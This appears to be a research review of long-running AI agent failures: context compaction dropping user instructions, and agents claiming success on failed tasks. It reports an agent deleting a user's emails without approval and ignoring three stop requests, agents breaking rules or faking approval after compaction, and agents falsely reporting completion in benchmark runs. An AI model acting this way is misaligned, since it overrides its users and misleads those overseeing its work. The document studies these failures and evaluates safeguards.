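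A review lowers a model's accuracy when it spoils more right answers than it fixes wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the review, *c* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The share that is right afterwards is *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, so the review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ad*. For a given *c*, the higher *a* is, the lower *d* must be for the review to help. Suppose a review fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. A model that starts at 90% accuracy rises to 90.5%. A model that starts at 95% drops to 92.75%, because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

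Sinha and colleagues tried this kind of review on the running sum. On every turn, they told the model to check its previous total, recalculating from the start if necessary, before adding the next number. Gemma3 models that wrote out their reasoning improved at first, but the checks used up the context window much sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Recalculating a long sum is no easier than keeping a running total, so the check was as likely to go wrong as the original calculation. Voting among several answers to the same turn, another way to catch errors without outside information, helped only slightly.

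Agents do have an advantage over a model rereading its own text, because each action returns new information. Duan and colleagues studied how agents recover from errors without outside help. When a run contained a pair of errors, agents recovered from the later one 56.8% of the time. That rate was 76.0% when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they were of different types. Agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful runs.

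This result is compatible with self-conditioning, even though experience with an error seems to help the agent the next time. Self-conditioning is about how often new mistakes occur, whereas Duan and colleagues measured what happens after a mistake. An agent could easily make more mistakes after a bad start and also get better at undoing a familiar one. The 76.0% may also overstate the benefit of experience, since some types of error are easy to recover from every time, which would raise the figure for matching pairs even if the agent learned nothing.

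A developer can also remove mistakes from the prompt instead of asking the model to correct them. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns of the running sum, accuracy improved, and it improved more the fewer turns they kept. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next step. The method is harder to use in most agent tasks, because the early turns contain instructions and findings that appear nowhere else.

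An earlier paper found that a retry goes wrong more often when the failed attempt is still in the context, and recommended clearing the context first. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of why agents built on small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, objects that this also deletes what the agent could have learned from the failure. AgentRewind is a workable compromise because it replaces the long failed attempt with a short note that keeps the lesson.

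### Longer tasks and the failures that remain

Agents now complete far longer tasks than they did when Sinha and colleagues published their experiment, whatever effect self-conditioning has on individual runs. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with the time horizon, a method described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to that time. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% success rate.

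Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks whose answers can be checked. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. METR's estimate of how long the horizon takes to double has fallen from seven months in 2025 to about 3.6 months.

The 27 hours are human working time, which doesn't translate directly into a number of steps. Difficulty for an AI also rises unevenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily with length elsewhere. Increasing the length of tasks an AI can complete from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30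 minutes to five hours.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, though even 12 hours is a large advance on 2025.

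These results are evidence against the most pessimistic view of compounding error, because a model whose error rate kept climbing after every mistake would be unlikely to finish a day's work half the time. METR's horizon also accounts for recovery, since an agent that makes mistakes can still succeed if it repairs them. It is therefore a more realistic measure than *pᵗ*, which counts any run with a mistake as a failure.

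Self-correction should work best on tasks with checkable answers. For example, an agent that writes software can often run it to see whether it works. Progress looks weaker where answers can't be checked this way. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

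A time horizon also doesn't measure how an agent reports its failures. By definition, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours fails about half of tasks of that length. The curve counts each attempt only as a success or a failure, so an agent that writes "I could not finish this" gets the same score as one that hands over broken work and calls it complete.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks of that length and complete 50. The first reports all 50 of its failures, while the second reports five and marks the other 45 as done. Their horizons are identical, but a user of the second agent receives 95 reports of completed work, 45 of which are false. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this kind of difference in the Carnegie Mellon experiment.

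A longer horizon could raise or lower the share of failures that an agent reports. An agent that gets better at checking its work may also get better at noticing when it has failed, and would then report more of its remaining failures. But the failures that survive its checks are likely to be hard to detect, and a person needs far longer to check the result of 27 hours' work than the result of one hour's. To find out which effect is stronger, an evaluator would have to record whether each run succeeded and, if it failed, what the agent claimed at the end.

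## Instructions lost when an agent summarises its own history

The longer an agent works, the more likely it is to fill its context window. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that a single run of some current benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models' context windows can hold. Harnesses usually handle this with compaction, which replaces the older history with a summary. The summary tends to describe the task well enough for the agent to continue, but it may leave out an instruction about what the agent must not do.

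### How compaction works

Suppose the firm with 26 hotel bookings asks the agent to suggest which ones to cancel, but to cancel nothing until the firm approves. The prompt grows as the agent opens each booking and its correspondence.

1. After each step, the harness compares the number of tokens in the prompt with a threshold. According to Salle and colleagues, harnesses usually set it at 90% to 95% of the context window.
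2. When the prompt reaches the threshold, the harness asks a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarise the work so far. The model writes that it is looking for unneeded bookings to cancel, that it has reviewed 17 of 26, and that four of those look unneeded.
3. The harness discards the old history and builds a new prompt from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.
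4. The agent reads the new prompt and makes its next tool call.

The hotel company's rule about refunds above €200 is still in the prompt because it is part of the system prompt, which the harness puts back. The firm's instruction to wait for approval was part of the conversation, and the summary left it out. Everything in the summary is true, so nothing in it alerts the agent to the omission, and the agent may well cancel the four bookings next.

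Summaries are much shorter than the histories they replace. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that summaries of histories of about 100,000 tokens averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model and the request. Summaries of histories a tenth as long were nearly the same length. As a run gets longer, each instruction therefore has to share about the same space with more material.

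Some harnesses offer pruning as a gentler alternative to compaction. Pruning trims old tool results and leaves the conversation alone, according to *Sessions and memory*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Developers can also leave compaction to the company that runs the model. With OpenAI's service, according to the same documentation, the provider chooses which messages to keep and does not have to keep every message the user wrote.

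### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected the OpenClaw agent to her email. It had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting messages without waiting for her approval.

Willison (2026) quotes Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times. It kept running commands, including one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and ended the processes there.

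Yue says that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. This is plausible, but the screenshot shows only commands and messages, not what the summary left out. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but had not worked out whether she had missed one. The agent's later admission that it had violated her instruction is no better as evidence than Gemini's explanation of the lost files.

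Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue sent messages telling it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the current run ended. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of her three messages consisted of that word alone.

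Reports disagree about how much email Yue lost. Fortune (2026) and Gizmodo reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, and *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford saying the same at a conference. Dataconomy gives a figure of over 200 emails. Windows Central and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) put it in the hundreds, while International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* puts it in the thousands. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails. "Entire inbox" is probably too strong, since the commands in the screenshot targeted older messages and spared those on a keep list. If "trash" meant the mail program's trash folder, Yue could also have restored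 what was in it.

She noticed the deletions because the commands appeared on her phone. If her account is right, no message appeared when the instruction was lost.

### The same task under controlled conditions

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. They gave an agent that ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. A script played the user. It asked the agent to go through everything and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to", and replied "keep going" whenever the agent paused. When the prompt passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with the same summary request that OpenClaw uses. The script then told the agent to continue, but never approved a deletion.

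| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions are not fully independent. The researchers ran the task 20 times up to the point of compaction, then continued each run five times with differently worded prompts, such as "Continue." and "Go on." The count of zero deletions before compaction therefore rests on 20 runs. An agent that deleted emails in 10% of runs would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a deletion, so the result doesn't prove that the agent always obeyed before compaction.

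The link between deletions and the missing instruction is stronger. The instruction was present in the summary in 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in two of those (8%). It deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). Most sessions without the instruction still had no deletions. The user had only asked for suggestions, and a summary that kept that part of the request would give the agent little reason to delete anything. In one session with deletions, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam. When told to continue, the agent deleted ten messages.

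### Thirteen deletions with the instruction in view

In the third condition, the researchers added the instruction to the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The agent resumed from the same summary and mailbox, so this drop is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. But in those 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction was in its prompt.

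In one of these, the agent wrote its own statement resembling an approval, then deleted an email. In another, it asked the user for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. None of the 13 had the user's approval.

This likely happened because the restated instruction conflicted with the rest of the summary. If the summary described the task as deleting spam, the agent could read "continue" as permission to delete it. Similar prompts had caused no harm before compaction, when the agent could still read the original request. A summary can therefore mislead an agent by changing the goal as well as by omitting a rule, and restoring the rule fixes only the omission. A stronger model than gpt-oss-120b, which dates from 2025, might handle the conflict better.

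### Constraints planted in long histories

One inbox and one instruction can't show how common the problem is, so Wang and colleagues also built ConPACT, a test suite for constraints. They define these as instructions about how to do a task that keep applying as the work goes on. They wrote 15, three for each of five types: what the agent may do, what information it may reveal, how it should reach an answer, which of several valid options it should prefer, and how it should format replies. One constraint is to draft emails but never send them.

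The researchers then collected 50 long histories each of ordinary chats, work with tools and web research, most of about 100,000 tokens. In the standard version, they added one constraint to the user's first message, introduced by "For the rest of this session", and had the history compacted. They paired every history with every constraint, giving 750 trials per method for each kind of history.

Retention is the share of trials in which the compacted text still contains the constraint, even in reworded form. GPT-5.4 classified the trials. A person labelled 50 examples without seeing its answers, and all 50 labels matched.

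| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's summary request | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's request | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
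| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's request | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

These figures average 17%, the headline result, but they range from 0% to 98%. The average includes two methods that don't write summaries and had almost no way to keep a constraint from the first message. Without those two, it is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini did far better than the open models, although the researchers tested it on longer histories of 220,000 tokens and in fewer trials. OpenClaw's request has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, which helps explain its results on tool use and research.

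The chat histories are an extreme case because each one joins about 128 separate conversations on related topics, and a model summarising them could easily assume that an instruction from the first no longer applies. But the research histories that the open models summarised each came from a single task, and those models still kept less than a fifth of the constraints.

Retention also depended on where the constraint appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's request, retention in tool-use histories rose from 36% for a constraint in the first message to 80% for one in the last message before compaction. Calling it "an important constraint" helped somewhat. Repeating it also helped, but the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 repeats. Retention reached about 90% in tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens.

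### From a missing constraint to a broken one

An agent can follow a constraint it has never seen because it would have behaved that way anyway. Wang and colleagues therefore measured compliance separately. After compaction, they gave the model a request that touched on the constraint and two possible responses, only one of which complied. They calculated effective retention as (*C* − *B*) / (*U* − *B*), where *C* is compliance after compaction, *B* is compliance with the full history and no constraint, and *U* is compliance when the constraint follows the summary directly. For gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's compaction request on tool-use histories, *C* was 58.5%, only 12.4 percentage points above the *B* of 46.1%. With *U* at 98.3%, effective retention was 23.8%.

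Compaction accounts for only part of that gap. With the full history and the constraint in its original place, compliance on the same test was only 65.1%. A constraint 100,000 tokens back in the prompt has much less effect than one the model has just read, even when the history hasn't been summarised.

Compaction had a clearer effect when the researchers let the model write its own reply or tool call. They used six constraints whose violation is easy to see. Compliance was 73.4% with the full history and 31.8% after compaction, close to the 27.8% without any constraint. Adding the constraint after the summary raised compliance to 99.7%. This test is closer to what agents do than the multiple-choice one, so it deserves more weight.

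Planted constraints may also be easier to lose than real ones, because they are unrelated to the surrounding work. To check this, the team found 126 constraints in the bug reports and feature requests that coding agents had been asked to resolve. One was to ignore certain errors about sending tracing data. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of these constraints. The model still chose the compliant response 80% to 86% of the time after compaction, compared with 93% to 98% when the researchers restated the constraint. Many of these constraints match what a sensible programmer would do anyway, which limits the harm from losing them.

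### Steady scores and disappearing rules

If compaction regularly deleted important information, agents that compact more often should do worse at their tasks. Salle and colleagues tested this with stronger models on three demanding benchmarks. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce machine-learning papers. In ProgramBench, they rebuild a program they can run but whose source code they can't see. In PostTrainBench, they train small language models. The team changed only the compaction threshold, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

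The compaction threshold hardly affected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. No other compaction method beat the ordinary summary.

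The tests covered three papers and two programs, usually with two runs per setting, so they could have missed a small effect. The PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support any conclusion. Even so, a model that can compact its history 15 times without an obvious loss of quality evidently keeps most of what it needs for the task.

An agent's summaries of its own history can omit its instructions, and in ProgramBench runs later summaries tended to omit more. The first message in each run forbids copying the original program, using the internet and basing the new program on the old one. These rules are not repeated later. A judge model checked which of them each summary still contained. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, the next summary cannot recover it, so the omission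 persists, much as a wrong value from an earlier turn stays in the prompt.

Part of that rise probably comes from the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. Claude also compacted less often, so the late summaries come mostly from the models that omitted more. The summary request explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, so it doesn't explain the omissions.

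Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. They identified 269 constraints that still applied when compaction occurred, and checked whether the next summary included each one.

| Kind of constraint | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |
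| All constraints | 19% |

With a second judge model, the estimated overall loss was 24.5%, with the same contrast between kinds of constraint. Both estimates are far below the losses in ConPACT. They are a better guide to what users of commercial products experience, because the sessions came from one such product, Claude Code, and the constraints arose from the work itself. Even by these figures, an instruction to leave something alone was missing from more than a third of the summaries that should have contained it.

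### Files can be read again

Salle and colleagues explain both results by where the information is stored. An agent that has forgotten what it built can check its files. It can often recover parts of the specification from them too, because a half-finished program shows what it is meant to do. But obeying a user's instruction to leave the payments module alone produces no file, so the agent can't recover that instruction if the summary omits it.

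The researchers call current benchmarks compaction-friendly because the goal is fixed, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's progress stays on disk. The score also usually depends on the finished work. An agent that forgot the ban on copying would get full marks if it rebuilt the program itself, and also if it copied the program and nobody checked.

The purpose of the summary probably also contributes. A model asked to record whatever will help it continue naturally lists unfinished work and the files involved. It can continue without a prohibition, and may even get further, so the prohibition seems unnecessary. By Yue's account, her agent lost the instruction to wait but kept the task of clearing out the inbox.

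### How often agents break the rules they have lost

Omitting a rule from a summary does no harm if the agent never has occasion to break it. Salle and colleagues checked for violations between each ProgramBench summary and the next, excluding runs in which the agent had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary omitted and 0.3% of those it contained. Among constraints that became relevant again in the real sessions, agents broke 29% (seven of 24) of those omitted and 19% (26 of 137) of those included. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that the omissions caused the violations. In ten of the 12 ProgramBench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction.

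Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much larger effect by making sure that the instruction mattered in every test. Each test starts with a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent does routine work until the harness compacts the history, and then the user asks for what the rule forbids. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden action. The study tested seven models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini.

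No model broke the rule while it was still in context. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rule. The rate was 0% when the summary included the rule and 38% when it did not. That comparison includes some histories that Chen had altered to provoke the loss, but three judge models rechecked 81 compacted runs and found almost the same rates, 0% and 40%.

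Violations rose almost entirely for rules that a model couldn't guess. They rose from 0% to 50% for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write only in English, but by only six percentage points for actions that models tend to refuse without being told, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that uses obviously harmful requests would miss most of these violations.

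Chen also had some models write summaries for others. Agents broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs when GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek-V4 wrote it. GLM-5.1 itself broke the rule in 53% of runs when it used DeepSeek-V4's summaries. How often an agent breaks the rule after compaction therefore depends heavily on which model wrote the summary, so a developer who switches to a cheaper summariser can change that rate even if the agent stays the same.

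The 30% is not a rate for everyday use, because Chen limited summaries to very few words. With 300 words available, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke rules in 7% of runs. With 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke rules in 28% of runs. Chen's results are compatible with those of Salle and colleagues if losing a rule rarely matters in a given stretch of work but matters a great deal when the user or the task then calls for the forbidden action.

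### Keeping instructions out of the summary

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's summary request telling the model to preserve every constraint from the user. On the chat histories, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3 30B. These gains were large, but most constraints were still lost.

The team's second method, which stores constraints separately, worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5 9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list. The harness keeps this list outside the conversation and attaches it to every summary. Retention was 93.7% on tool use, 95.1% on research and 90.3% on chat, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. Retention was lowest, at 88.2%, for constraints on what the agent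 may do, the kind that protect inboxes.

It isn't clear that this method would have saved Yue's email. The small model is meant to keep only instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. "Don't action until I tell you to" referred to one inbox, so the model might have treated it as part of the current task and left it off the list. The inbox experiment doesn't settle the question because it only compared a plain summary with a restated instruction.

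Chen's version, called constraint pinning, also keeps rules away from the summariser. The harness puts them back word for word after each compaction and checks that they are present. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of similar but permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

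The 0% is encouraging, but it comes from tests in which the agent makes a single decision about a request that plainly conflicts with the rule. In the inbox experiment, the agent was partway through a long task, and its summary could itself point towards deletion. Restating the instruction there still left 13 violations in 100 sessions. Pinning also requires a rule that someone can quote, so it can't protect an understanding that the user and the agent never put into words. A pinned instruction must also expire at the right time. Once a user approves a list of deletions, "don't act until I tell you to" no longer applies to that list, and a harness that keeps repeating it will confuse the agent.

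Simpler measures can help too. Chen found no violations when the harness kept the oldest message intact and shortened only what came later. That wouldn't have protected Yue's instruction, which, according to Tom's Hardware, she gave partway through a session about other accounts. Keeping all of the user's messages would have preserved it, and they were tiny compared with the emails. Pruning old tool results first might have freed enough space without any summarising.

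An instruction can also be kept safe in a file on disk, provided the harness reloads the file after compaction. After the deletions, Yue's agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that such a file survives compaction, but Chen found that rules from memory disappeared almost as often as ordinary instructions when they were part of the history being summarised.

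All of these methods deliver the instruction to the model, which can still disregard it. A better safeguard for deletions is to have the harness reject every call to the delete tool until the user has approved a list of messages. The delete tool in the inbox experiment had no such check, and a reliable one would have prevented the deletions in the 13 sessions as well as the 30. This approach works only when the forbidden action goes through a tool that ordinary code can block. An instruction such as "check the original source before you cite it" can't be enforced this way, and the agent can follow it only if the text is still in the prompt.

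## Agents that report work they have not done

A user who hands a task to an agent may read only its closing message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in. A false success like this can result from a tool fault or from the agent stopping before the last step.

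### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado analysed 9,876 runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the public results of τ²-bench. In this benchmark, a language model plays a customer who contacts an airline, a shop or a phone company, and the agent has to follow the company's rules and use its tools. A program then passes or fails the run, mainly by comparing the final records with those a correct run would leave.

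Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by searching the closing message for two kinds of phrases. Some claim completion, such as "successfully" or "has been", and others admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot". A failed run with a claim and no admission counts as a false success, and one with an admission and no claim counts as an honest failure. Runs with both or neither are ambiguous. The paper's text gives slightly varying ranges for the airline and retail results, so the shares below come from its results table.

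| Setting | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | Ambiguous, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% | 6% |

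The 616 false successes are 36% of the failures but about 6% of all runs. The first percentage measures how often agents that fail claim success, and the second measures how often customers get a false report. The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks each, one agent fails five and claims success on four of those, while another fails 40 and claims success on ten of those. The first agent misreports 80% of its failures and the second 25%, but the second gives customers 2.5 times as many false reports.

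Someone who receives a confident claim of completion needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful run also ended with such a claim, 616 of 8,762 claims were false, or 7%.

The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani read the Qwen model's reasoning and found arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. This is weak evidence against reasoning in general, since reasoning helped other Qwen models resist false tool results.

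### What a failing grade can hide

A run can fail even when the agent's claim is true. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an airline or retail run passes only if the database is right and the agent has told the customer everything essential. Scoring in Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, also includes information the agent must relay. If an agent issues a refund but leaves out a required detail, the run fails, and Advani's method would label "your refund has been processed" a false success even though the refund was issued.

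The tasks also contain mistakes. *SABER* (2025), an audit of the original τ-bench, found contradictory booking policies, and shop tasks with instructions to use "the credit card" when the customer had several. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50. *𝜏³-Bench*, a newer release from Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, corrects wrong expected actions in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Some of the failures Advani counted may therefore have been correct runs.

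Annotators who read 200 of the failed runs agreed with the phrase search in 91.5% of cases. This supports the search's accuracy in classifying closing messages, but the sample left out the ambiguous runs and doesn't show whether each run was graded correctly. The 616 are best described as failed runs that ended with a claim of completion. The agent probably did what it claimed in some of them, and some of the 361 ambiguous runs may contain false claims that the search missed.

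### A customer who can check

The telecom tasks differ because *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools as well, so both sides can act on the same simulated phone service. If the agent says that mobile data is working again, the customer can check the phone and reply that it isn't. Advani suggests that this is why only 3% of telecom failures ended in a false claim.

The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Telecom is the only setting of this kind in the data, it produced 15 false successes, and repairing a phone connection differs from changing a reservation in other ways. The phrase search also includes many terms for refunds, orders and bookings, and may miss claims to have fixed a phone. Missed claims can't explain the whole difference, because even if every ambiguous telecom run contained a false claim, the share would rise only to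 21%, less than half the airline figure.

An airline's customers usually can't look inside its database, but if the booking system itself sends them the updated reservation, they can compare it with the agent's message.

### An older test with a status field

Advani also analysed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret a closing message. A separate program tests whether the apps' data changed correctly.

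Of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a status, 1,425 (75.8%) had reported success. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so this result is weak evidence about current agents. It covers only two of the four agent designs, because agents built on the other two never wrote "fail". Another 1,042 runs of the two designs covered stopped without a status. If all of those failed, false reports of success made up about 49% of the failures.

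In the same data, agents using the two designs reported "success" in 2,014 runs, but 1,425 of those runs (about 71%) had failed. Agents falsely claimed success in 88% of failed runs on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. In failed runs on the easiest tasks, agents that claimed success had made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that reported failure, which suggests that many claimed success after doing too little.

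### Why language-model judges missed them

Developers often use an LLM judge to decide whether a run succeeded. Advani tested five judges on a sample of the τ²-bench runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A judge that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1.

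The best result from any judge was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Checklists and instructions to go through the run turn by turn didn't help. Giving the judge the task's full specification, including the actions a correct agent would take, didn't help either, and Claude scored 0.63 with it.

The agent's closing message appears to be a large part of the problem. Advani compared the scores that judges gave to false successes and honest failures. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that ignored the wording should have scored them about equally, for an AUROC near 0.5. The judges got between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the honest failure as the worse run. A confident claim makes a failure look like a success, so it is harder to recognise than a failure the agent admits.

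These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. Mistakes in the benchmark also limit any judge's score, because a judge loses credit when it correctly approves a run that was wrongly marked as a failure.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best AUROC of 0.54, but that result is much weaker evidence because the sample contained only failed runs. In half of them the agent falsely claimed success, and in the other half it admitted failure. A perfect judge would have marked every run as failed and scored about 0.5.

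### Why a simpler classifier did better

A much simpler program separated false successes from genuine ones more reliably. It counts words and pairs of words in the run, gives more weight to those rare in other runs, and learns from graded examples which ones tend to appear in false successes. Its AUROC was 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. It takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

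The classifier does better because it was trained on graded runs of the same kind, whereas a judge has to infer what went wrong from the transcript. But the classifier only estimates how likely a run is to be a false success, based on how similar runs turned out, and doesn't check any records.

The method may be circular. Every false success contains a claim phrase because Advani used those phrases to label it, while a genuine success may end without one, for example when the agent was right to refuse a request. A classifier would therefore do fairly well just by recognising the labelling phrases, and "has been", "successfully" and "refund of" are among the features the actual classifier relied on most.

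Advani ran three controls:

- Removing the 30 most useful features lowered AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939.
- Training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone.
- On AppWorld, where the labels come from the status field and the classifier sees only the sequence of calls, AUROC was 0.95.

The first two controls make it unlikely that the classifier only recognises the labelling phrases. But their scores match those from a random division of the runs, in which the same task can appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could have learned to recognise difficult tasks. The AppWorld control has no overlap in text, but its test data again contained only failed runs. It shows that false claims and admissions follow different patterns of calls, but not whether a classifier can find a false claim among true ones.

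Advani also estimated that human reviewers who read the 10% of runs that looked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. These figures aren't comparable because the two tests had different proportions of false successes. The reported precision implies about 7% of runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. When half the runs are false successes, reading a tenth of the runs can uncover at most about a fifth of the false successes, however good the judge is. AUROC doesn't depend on that proportion, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

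In another test, GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims. The rewritten runs were false successes by the paper's definition, but the classifier gave only ten of them a probability above one half. Its score also dropped to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. A company could train such a classifier on its own cases and use it to choose which runs an employee should read, but half of the runs it flags at the 10% setting are false alarms.

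### Checking the records after every run

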